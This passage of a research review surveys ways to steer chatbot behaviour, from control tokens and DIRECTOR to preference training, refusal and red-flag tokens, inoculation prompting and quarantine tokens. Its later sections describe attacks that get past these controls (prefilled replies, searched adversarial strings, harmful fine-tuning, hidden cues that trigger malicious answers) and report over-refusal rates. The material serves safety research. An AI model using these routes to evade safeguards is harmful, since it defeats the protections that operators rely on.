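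The researchers also used these scores to select 800,000 clean turns from 2.5 million turns of pretraining dialogue and fine-tuned LaMDA on them. The table shows the percentage of replies that crowdworkers judged to have each quality. The replies judged for safety came from conversations designed to be provocative.

| Version | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 2 billion parameters | 84.8 | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 |
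| Pretrained, 137 billion | 88.0 | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 |
| With scoring and clean data, 137 billion | 94.6 | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 |
| Final LaMDA, which can also look things up | 95.2 | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 |

Scoring and clean data together cut the share of unsafe replies from 12.0% to 5.4%, while making the model almost 70 times as large had cut it only from 15.2% to 12.0%. The table doesn't separate the effect of scoring from that of the clean data. Specificity also rose substantially. LaMDA's raters judged whether a reply was specific to what the user had said, whereas See and colleagues' specificity token could only favor rare words.

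Like control tokens, scoring can't produce a reply the model wouldn't otherwise write, so if all the candidates are bad, the selected reply will be bad too.

### Steering every word

DIRECTOR applies a score earlier, while the chatbot is still writing. Arora and colleagues gave one network two outputs at each position. The first is the usual probability of each possible next word. The second estimates, for each of those words, how likely the text is to be acceptable if that word comes next. The chatbot combines them:

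P(w) = (1/Z) × P_LM(w) × P_class(acceptable | w)^γ

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and γ sets how much weight the classifier gets. Suppose the next word has a 60% chance of being an insult and a 40% chance of being "sorry". The classifier scores the insult 0.5 and "sorry" 0.9. With γ at 5, the value used in the best safety model, the insult's probability falls to about 7% and that of "sorry" rises to about 93%.

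DIRECTOR combines its two outputs using Bayes' rule, as FUDGE does, but FUDGE needs a second network that scores one candidate word at a time. DIRECTOR's outputs share nearly all of one network, which scores every word at once. The network learns from ordinary text through the first output and from labelled good and bad examples through the second, so a bad example directly lowers the probability of the words in it.

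Arora and colleagues tested this on a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot that had only been pretrained on Reddit, the kind of network on which Xu and colleagues had first tried their safety and style tokens. It replied to toxic comments from Wikipedia:

| Method | Replies a classifier judged safe | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 60.7% | 0.23 |
| Picking the safest finished reply | 74.6% | 0.25 |
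| FUDGE | 62.8% | 1.99 |
| PACER, a variant of FUDGE | 73.1% | 3.73 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 0.32 |

The classifier that scored the replies was trained on much the same data as the methods it scored, but people agreed with the result. They judged 107 of 150 DIRECTOR replies safe, compared with 54 for the plain chatbot. Some of the safe replies were rather generic, such as an apology for hurting the user's feelings. The experiment did not include a "Safe" token, which would have been easy to add, so there is no way to tell how much of the improvement over tokens comes from the new design.

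DIRECTOR also reduced repetition, which See and colleagues had been unable to control with a token because people rarely repeat themselves. To get bad examples, Arora and colleagues had the language model GPT-2 write text and then automatically marked the repeated phrases. After training, the share of two-word sequences that were repeats fell from 17.8% to 3.8%. Simply blocking repeated three-word sequences worked about as well, but the result shows that a developer can use a model's own faults as training data.

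Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, moved the steering into training. Their method, LOT, starts with two helper chatbots, one fine-tuned on toxic messages and one on safe ones. The main chatbot then trains on

loss = ξ × L − γ × D(p, p_toxic) + λ × D(p, p_safe)

L is the ordinary loss for predicting human replies. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of next-word probabilities are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The loss falls as the chatbot's probabilities move away from the toxic helper's and toward the safe helper's, and the three weights set how much each term counts. After training, the developer can discard both helpers, so the chatbot replies as fast as before.

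Khalatbari and colleagues tested the method on a small BlenderBot that replied to single messages. LOT cut the chatbot's toxicity score from 3.13 to 0.61. Fine-tuning the original chatbot on only the safe messages cut the score to 1.16, more than three quarters of LOT's improvement. Clean data was also a strong competitor in the tests of the "Safe" token. In human comparisons, LOT was nearly twice as safe as a rival method called Defender, but the judges did not compare it with the chatbot trained on clean data.

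### Examples in the prompt

All these methods need training, so a developer who discovers a new kind of attack has to collect data and train again. Meade and colleagues tried to avoid retraining by using language models that can pick up a pattern from examples in their input. When a user sends a message, a program searches a collection for ten similar conversations in which someone responded well to an unsafe remark, and puts them in front of the message. The model then continues the text. To deal with a new attack, the developer only has to add good responses to the collection.

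The researchers tested the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT on about 1,000 messages designed to provoke unsafe replies. The second column shows an automatic measure of whether the reply fits the message.

| Method | Safe | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Plain OPT | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 77.6% | 87.0% |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| DIRECTOR | 79.8% | 72.0% |

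The examples made replies nearly as safe as DIRECTOR did, without the loss of relevance. Even examples chosen at random helped, although similar ones usually worked better.

Human judges compared 30-billion-parameter versions of OPT and BlenderBot 3 on the same kind of messages. OPT was given examples, and BlenderBot 3 used only the part that writes replies. The judges found OPT more engaging by 55% to 22%, with the rest tied, and its replies more considerate by 62% to 11%.

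Meade and colleagues conclude that making replies safer did not make them less engaging, but one of their results suggests otherwise. On messages from ProsocialDialog, the dataset the examples came from, judges found plain OPT more engaging than OPT with examples by 46% to 35%. The examples also made the replies less varied, and the model has to process ten extra conversations for every reply.

The method replaces a token with a demonstration. A demonstration can convey things that are hard to label, such as how to object to a bigoted remark without insulting the person who made it. The method needs a model that can imitate examples in its prompt. See and colleagues' small LSTM, trained on tweets and persona chats, probably could not do this.

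### From a list of settings to ordinary language

LaMDA already showed that a sentence could replace a control token for some purposes. The researchers gave it the role of Mount Everest without labelling any training data for that role. They started the conversation with the greeting "Hi, I'm Mount Everest. What would you like to know about me?" Crowdworkers judged that 91% of its messages fitted the role. The version with no fine-tuning scored 85%, although only 18% of its messages were helpful.

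OpenAI then trained models specifically to follow written requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

1. Hired labellers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Labellers had written most of these prompts, and OpenAI's customers the rest.
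2. The model wrote several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and labellers ranked them. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings.
3. The first model wrote responses to about 31,000 more prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to get higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The bigger the difference between two scores, the more likely a labeller is to prefer the higher one:

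P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Only 8.4% of the prompts in the ranking data were chat, so the test was not specific to chatbots.

With written requests, developers don't have to decide in advance which attributes to control. A control token means nothing to a model that hasn't been trained on it, but a model trained to follow instructions can handle requests that combine words it has already learned. For example, InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in other languages, and could answer questions about computer code, though both were very rare in its fine-tuning data.

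Adding instructions to the training data was not enough; what people asked for and how they judged the answers also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks with written instructions. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred the two resulting models to a baseline only 27% and 30% of the time, compared with 73% for InstructGPT.

The rankings apply to the whole response in its context. A labeller can prefer a calm reply that also answers the question to a calm one that doesn't, a distinction that the label "calm" leaves out. In theory, this changes what training can achieve. Training of this kind usually penalizes a model for straying too far from its starting point. With that penalty, perfect training would give

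P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Like the formula for a control token, this reweights replies that the model could already write. But a token treats two replies with the same label alike, while the reward can separate them.

In the earlier example, a hateful remark gets friendly agreement 40% of the time, a neutral comment 40% and an insult 20%. A "Safe" token based on the reply alone made agreement more common. If the reward model instead scores the neutral comment two points above the other replies, and β is 1, the neutral comment rises to 83%, while agreement falls to 11% and the insult to 6%. A token could also reduce agreement if its labels took the conversation into account, but those labels would be harder for the network to learn.

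Ranking the model's own responses also exposes faults that people rarely have. The labels on BlenderBot's training data described what people had said, so they contained little information about chatbot faults such as repeating itself or falsely claiming to own a dog. A labeller who reads the model's responses can mark these faults down. For the same reason, BlenderBot's developers kept collecting conversations after its release. ParlAI reports that training on data from 6 million chat interactions raised BlenderBot 3's share of good messages from 85.3% to 94.4%.

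InstructGPT's gains in safety were smaller than its gains in following instructions. When the prompt asked for respectful language, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues listed safety control tokens among earlier methods but did not test them, so a better safety result in this study can't be why preference training replaced tokens. Preference training produced a model that was better at nearly everything customers asked for, and they could ask it for respectful language too.

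By 2023, Meade and colleagues could describe preference training and safety filters as the two widely adopted ways to make a chatbot safer.

### One request, several methods

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to "be calm, ask fewer questions and decline medical advice". The table shows what each method would need.

| Method | What the developer has to supply | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Control tokens | Labels for calmness and questions, plus training replies that decline medical advice | The combination may be rare in the training data |
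| Scoring finished replies | Ratings of many replies for each quality | No candidate may have all three |
| DIRECTOR | Good and bad examples of each quality | Avoiding advice is not the same as declining it politely |
| Separate classifier | A detector for medical questions and a stock reply | It does nothing about tone or questions |
| Examples in the prompt | A few conversations that show all three | The model may copy the wrong feature of the examples |
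| Instruction-following model | The sentence itself | The model may ignore or misread part of it |

Control tokens suit calmness and question-asking fairly well, and researchers had working versions of both. Medical advice is harder because the chatbot should decline only when the user asks for it, so a fixed token has to change replies in some conversations without affecting the rest. The data also has to contain people declining to give advice, which they seldom do in small talk. BlenderBot 3's developers used a detector and prewritten messages to handle medical advice.

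The biggest practical difference is probably that with an instruction-following model, the developer can try an instruction immediately and reword it if the result is poor. Adding an attribute to a token-based chatbot meant finding labels, training a classifier, labelling the data and fine-tuning the network, and the developer learned only at the end whether the network could control the attribute.

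### What developers gave up

A written request is less exact than a control token. "Ask fewer questions" doesn't specify how many, whereas See and colleagues could set the rate to 30% and then count the questions. Their token had eleven settings and Smith and colleagues' had 217, so a developer could test every setting before release. Developers can't test every request that someone might write, and two requests that mean the same thing to a person may affect a model differently.

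Control tokens also require little extra computation. Each adds one item to the input, whereas Meade and colleagues' method adds ten conversations and a separate classifier adds a second network. Developers can change a token between replies without retraining. They can also adjust LaMDA's safety threshold and DIRECTOR's γ this way, but the weights in LOT and the preferences in InstructGPT are fixed once training ends.

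A user of a hosted chatbot can't change a control token that the software reserves for the developer. Written instructions reach the model as text, much like the user's messages, and a user can try to get the model to ignore them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT sometimes fails to follow instructions even when nobody is trying to interfere. LaMDA, playing Mount Everest, sometimes referred to the mountain in the third person.

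This advantage of tokens is limited, because a chatbot's behavior can vary even when its token stays the same. Smith and colleagues' best chatbot missed its target style in most replies, and chatbots with a fixed style still partly copied a hostile user's tone.

### Settings in present-day chatbots

Developers now put many of these choices in a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's system prompt for its Claude 4 models, published in May 2025, includes an instruction to avoid overwhelming people with more than one question per response. See and colleagues needed labelled data and a retrained network to control how often their chatbot asked questions.

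Short menus of styles have also returned. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT users four preset personalities called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. To the user, these presets work much like style tokens, though users can also write their own instructions.

Developers still use separate classifiers for safety. In early 2025, Anthropic described two that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so developers can update the rules by editing the list and retraining them. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4% with the classifiers.

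## Do labels work better in pretraining, or when the model writes them itself?

Labels usually work better when a model learns them in pretraining, as Xu and colleagues' experiments had suggested. Their "Safe" token helped a 400-million-parameter network trained with it from the start far more than it helped the finished BST 2.7B. Having the model write the label itself lets the label change from one message to the next and lets the operator adjust how readily the model uses it. Neither method has reliably kept a model out of its "bad" mode.

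### Labelling every sentence

Xu and colleagues' two networks differed in size and training data, as well as in when they got the token. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Their networks all had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens of general text. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity. Sentences that scored below a toxicity threshold got the token "good" in front of them, and the rest got "bad". When the researchers used the network, they started each text with "good".

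Each network then wrote 4,096 texts, and the classifier scored their toxicity from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.0141 for a network trained without labels and 0.0011 for the network with tokens, about a thirteenth as much. The same classifier had made the labels, so the true improvement may be smaller.

Gehman and colleagues' "nontoxic" token had little effect on a network of the same size. They added it in fine-tuning and labelled whole documents, whereas Korbak and colleagues found that labelling sentences worked much better. A label for a whole web page is a poor guide to any particular sentence on it.

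Korbak and colleagues tested timing by adding labels only after 50% or 90% of training. These networks stayed clearly more toxic than the one trained with labels throughout, and the gap was wider for the network that switched later. A shortage of unsafe examples may explain why the token had so little effect on BST 2.7B, but it can't explain this result, because the late labels covered the same kind of web text as the early ones. Switching later also meant training on fewer labels in total, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels need to come early or just need to be numerous.

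The model trained with tokens was also less toxic than the one trained on text with toxic documents removed, although that kind of method had beaten safety tokens in Gehman's and Baheti's tests. Its word probabilities stayed closer to GPT-3's, a similarity the researchers used as a rough measure of general ability.

Google used the idea the same year in a commercial model, PaLM 2, which came with control tokens for toxicity (Synced, 2023). Google advertised the model's built-in control over toxic generation. Korbak and colleagues note that Google got good results by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining text, so a developer may not have to score all of it.

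### A tag to steer away from

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. They scattered a single tag, meaning "potentially unsafe content", through the harmful passages at about 5% of positions, and left safe text untagged. The model learned to predict the tag wherever a text was turning harmful.

The developer never puts this tag in the input. Instead, a version of beam search called SafeBeam checks how likely the tag is to come next. At each step it

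1. extends every partial reply with several possible next words,
2. computes the probability that the tag would follow each extended reply,
3. discards the half with the highest probabilities, and
4. keeps the most likely replies among the rest.

The tag was one of several changes to the training data. Maini and colleagues also rewrote harmful passages to explain their risks, turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and added moral lessons. They then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training, and measured how often it went along with harmful requests:

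| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full method, with the tag and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Before the mathematics training, all models given ordinary safety training complied with almost no harmful requests, so a test at that stage would not have shown the difference.

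Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tag only in fine-tuning, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. They compare this with about 8% for the tag in pretraining and conclude that the early tag is nearly four times as good. But the model with the late tag had standard pretraining, without the rewritten passages, refusals or moral lessons, so it is fairer to compare each model with its own starting point. Pretraining still does better on that comparison, but by a smaller margin. The late tag lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to about 30%, a cut of roughly a quarter, while the early tag, with SafeBeam, lowered it from 20.0% to 8.4%, a cut of more than half.

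In the follow-up *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started all these changes at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. Before the changes started, the model saw only safe text. With SafeBeam, harmful requests succeeded least often when the changes started at the beginning. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% usually worked better.

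There was also an exception for SafeBeam when an attacker used an algorithm to find strings of characters that made the model comply. The models that started at 20% or 60% resisted this attack much better than the one that started at the beginning. Sam and colleagues don't have a tested explanation. Their results support putting the tag in pretraining, but not the rule that earlier is always better.

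### Labels the text can't overwrite

A control token normally sits in the same stream of text as the user's message. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) gives the labels a separate channel. Its 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, has one network that encodes the labels and another that generates the text. The second network can use the labels, but the text cannot change how the first network represents them.

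The labels are also much more detailed than "good" and "bad". The researchers ran pretraining text through another language model, recorded which of that model's internal features were active in each passage, and grouped the features into 844 units, each described in words. Each passage's label listed units that were present or absent. An operator can describe a concept in a sentence, and a small additional model converts it into settings for the units.

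Castillo and colleagues tested 50 concepts against an attacker that added text to the user's request to make the concept disappear from the reply. They compared Mancelle-3B with Pythia, a model of similar size fine-tuned to follow either a written instruction or a list of labels. The second column shows how much of the original concept score survived when a language model wrote the attacks. The third shows results against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

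| Version | Score kept | Concepts removed by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, labels in pretraining | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Pythia, written instruction | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, list of labels | 73% | 11 of 33 |

Without an attack, the Pythia version with a written instruction expressed the concepts more strongly than Mancelle-3B did, so the new design's advantage is mainly its resistance to interference.

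The experiment can't distinguish the effect of early labels from that of the separate channel. It also tested general concepts, not safety in particular. Castillo and colleagues estimate that producing rich labels for enough text to avoid repeating any would take about half as much computing as pretraining. They instead went through a smaller collection nearly ten times, and they blame this repetition for slightly lower scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

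### Letting the model decide when to refuse

When nobody sets Mancelle-3B's labels, the model predicts them for the next passage and then writes the passage to match them. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) applied a simpler version of this idea to when a model should decline to answer.

They fine-tuned Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on conversations in which every response began with one of two tokens, "refuse" or "respond". The model learned to write the token first and then a matching response. In use, the software reads off the probability of the first token and applies a threshold T:

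token = "refuse" if P(refuse | x) > T, otherwise "respond"

Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.3 for a question about medicine. An operator can get an answer by setting T to 0.5 or a refusal by setting it to 0.1, without retraining the model. In an example from the paper, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". The model points out that H. G. Wells wrote it when the threshold is low, but replies that Orwell wrote it in 1952 when the threshold is high.

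An operator who supplies an ordinary control token gets the same kind of reply to every message. If the model predicts the token instead, the token can change with each message, and the operator can see its probability and adjust the threshold. This suits attributes that should depend on the message, such as refusal, since a fixed "refuse" token would make the model refuse everything. Mielke and colleagues had the same problem with stated confidence and trained a second model to choose the token for each answer, whereas here one model both chooses the token and writes the reply.

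The test set had 1,000 requests that the model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Even without a threshold, training with the tokens raised the F1 score for refusing correctly from 91.8 to 94.0 out of 100. It also reduced the share of answerable requests that the model refused from 18.2% to 13.3%.

Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refusal tokens, one for each kind of reason. Across the different models they trained, refusal rates were lowest for requests that treat the model as a person and for questions with no determinate answer, so they lowered the threshold for those two tokens to 0.1:

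| Version | Refused: treats model as a person | Refused: no determinate answer | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens, no threshold | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Five tokens, lower threshold for two | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% |
| One token, lower threshold | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% |

The operator could use separate tokens to make the model stricter about two kinds of request while barely worsening its responses to others. Using one token for everything produced about twice as many wrong refusals at the same threshold.

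The response doesn't always match the token. After "refuse", the model answered in 29 of 1,048 cases, often by saying that it had no personal opinions and then summarizing other people's. After "respond", it refused in 46 of 323 cases. The token probabilities are also only roughly accurate, so an operator has to find a good threshold by trial and error.

Unlike a supplied token, a predicted token depends on the user's message, so a cleverly worded harmful request may lower the probability of a refusal token. A user who can insert "respond" at the start of the model's answer can skip the decision, and Jain and colleagues say a hosted service should not allow this.

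### A flag in the middle of a reply

A refusal token comes before the answer, when the model has seen only the request. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a "red flag" token at any point in a harmful reply. BlenderBot 2 also marked unsafe replies, but only at the end.

For each harmful reply in the training data, the researchers picked a random position and trained the model to predict the flag at the positions up to that point. The training loss has three parts:

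loss = a × D_harmless + b × D_after − c × Σ log P(flag | request, reply so far)

D_harmless measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's in ordinary conversations. D_after measures the same change in the part of a harmful reply after the flag. These two terms keep the model close to the original, and the last term teaches it to write the flag. The weights a, b and c set how much each term counts. None of the terms rewards the model for writing harmful words, so this training creates no "Unsafe" setting.

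The software blocks the reply if the flag's probability passes a threshold, which was 0.001 for two of the three models tested and 0.01 for the third. Xhonneux and colleagues counted a defence as successful if the model refused or raised the flag. On 159 harmful requests, the defence was nearly perfect when the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's reply, and when the attacker made the same request up to 16 times.

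A simpler version, with the flag only at the start of the reply, did about as well against those attacks. The movable flag did better in another test, in which an attacker had fine-tuned the model on about 100 harmful examples. The researchers had stored the flag training in a small add-on module, and when they put the module back after the attack, the movable flag still separated harmful replies from harmless ones much better than the fixed one.

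Attackers who could alter the model's internal numbers got past the flag on two of the three models. The flag protects a hosted service that acts on it, but people who run the model on their own computers can still read flagged replies, so they have little need to get past it.

### Adjustable safety and inoculation

Other researchers let the operator choose the label. In *Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models*, Tuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) made safety and helpfulness adjustable in one model, without collecting new human labels, so that it could be cautious in one product and more forthcoming in another. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a set of learned tokens for each category of harm. An operator switches a restriction on or off by adding or removing its tokens, without changing the model. The number of combinations grows exponentially with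 the number of categories, as it did with styles, and the tokens can make the model refuse harmless requests.

Inoculation prompting replaces the "Unsafe" token with a sentence that is used only in training. In a harmless example, *Inoculation Prompting* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the sentence was removed.

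The proposed explanation is that training changes a model less when the text is less surprising. The sentence already accounts for the Spanish, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. This only works if the sentence already means something to the model. When models were trained on insecure code, a prompt that described the fault prevented wider misbehavior, but a similar prompt that left it out did not. An arbitrary token also failed, because it meant nothing to the model. A control token doesn't need a prior meaning, because it gets one from its training examples.

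The method also depends on how the model responds to the sentence before training, because prompts that bring out a trait more strongly tend to suppress it better afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behavior often failed to produce it, perhaps because the model refused.

### Can a developer lock the "bad" mode?

If a model behaves badly only after a certain token, a developer could prevent that behavior by blocking the token. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* for their "quarantine token", an invented word that the software can stop the model from writing. Korbak's earlier thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes a similar approach, setting the probability of both "good" and "bad" to zero while the model wrote.

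Blocking a token prevents the model from writing it, and O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the behavior goes away too. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in "quarantine" mode and behave well otherwise. Next they fine-tuned it on about 18,000 examples of dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice, with a system prompt stating that it was in quarantine mode. Then they removed the token and asked new questions.

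Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not had the special preparation. On six broader tests of misbehavior, the rates were 17% and 41%. The preparation therefore cut bad behavior without the token by more than half, but a good deal remained. Still without the token, the model misbehaved more when prompts resembled the training prompts. The results did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model of the same family, and ordinary inoculation prompting prevented risky advice better.

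A model can pick up cues that nobody intended as labels. Developers can block a known control token, but they can't list every cue of this kind. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers, with no label on either. The model gave malicious answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt told it to format its answer as Python code. Inoculated models also misbehaved in response to such cues, and even innocent prompts could trigger this if their structure resembled the inoculation prompt. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

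Blocking the "bad" label probably falls short because a model with no label in front of it still estimates from the conversation which kind of text it is in, and a hostile user writes part of that conversation. Forcing the "good" label should work better because it replaces that estimate, but the reply still depends on what the user has said. When Korbak and colleagues used InstructGPT to write prompts to provoke their networks, the network trained with control tokens remained far less toxic than the one trained without them, but its toxicity kept rising through all ten rounds of attack.

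Mancelle-3B comes closest to a control that users can't override, because their text can't change the labels the operator has set. Castillo and colleagues' attackers, though, were trying to remove a concept rather than elicit harmful text. An attack that was allowed to write directly into 14 of the model's layers removed most of the steering.
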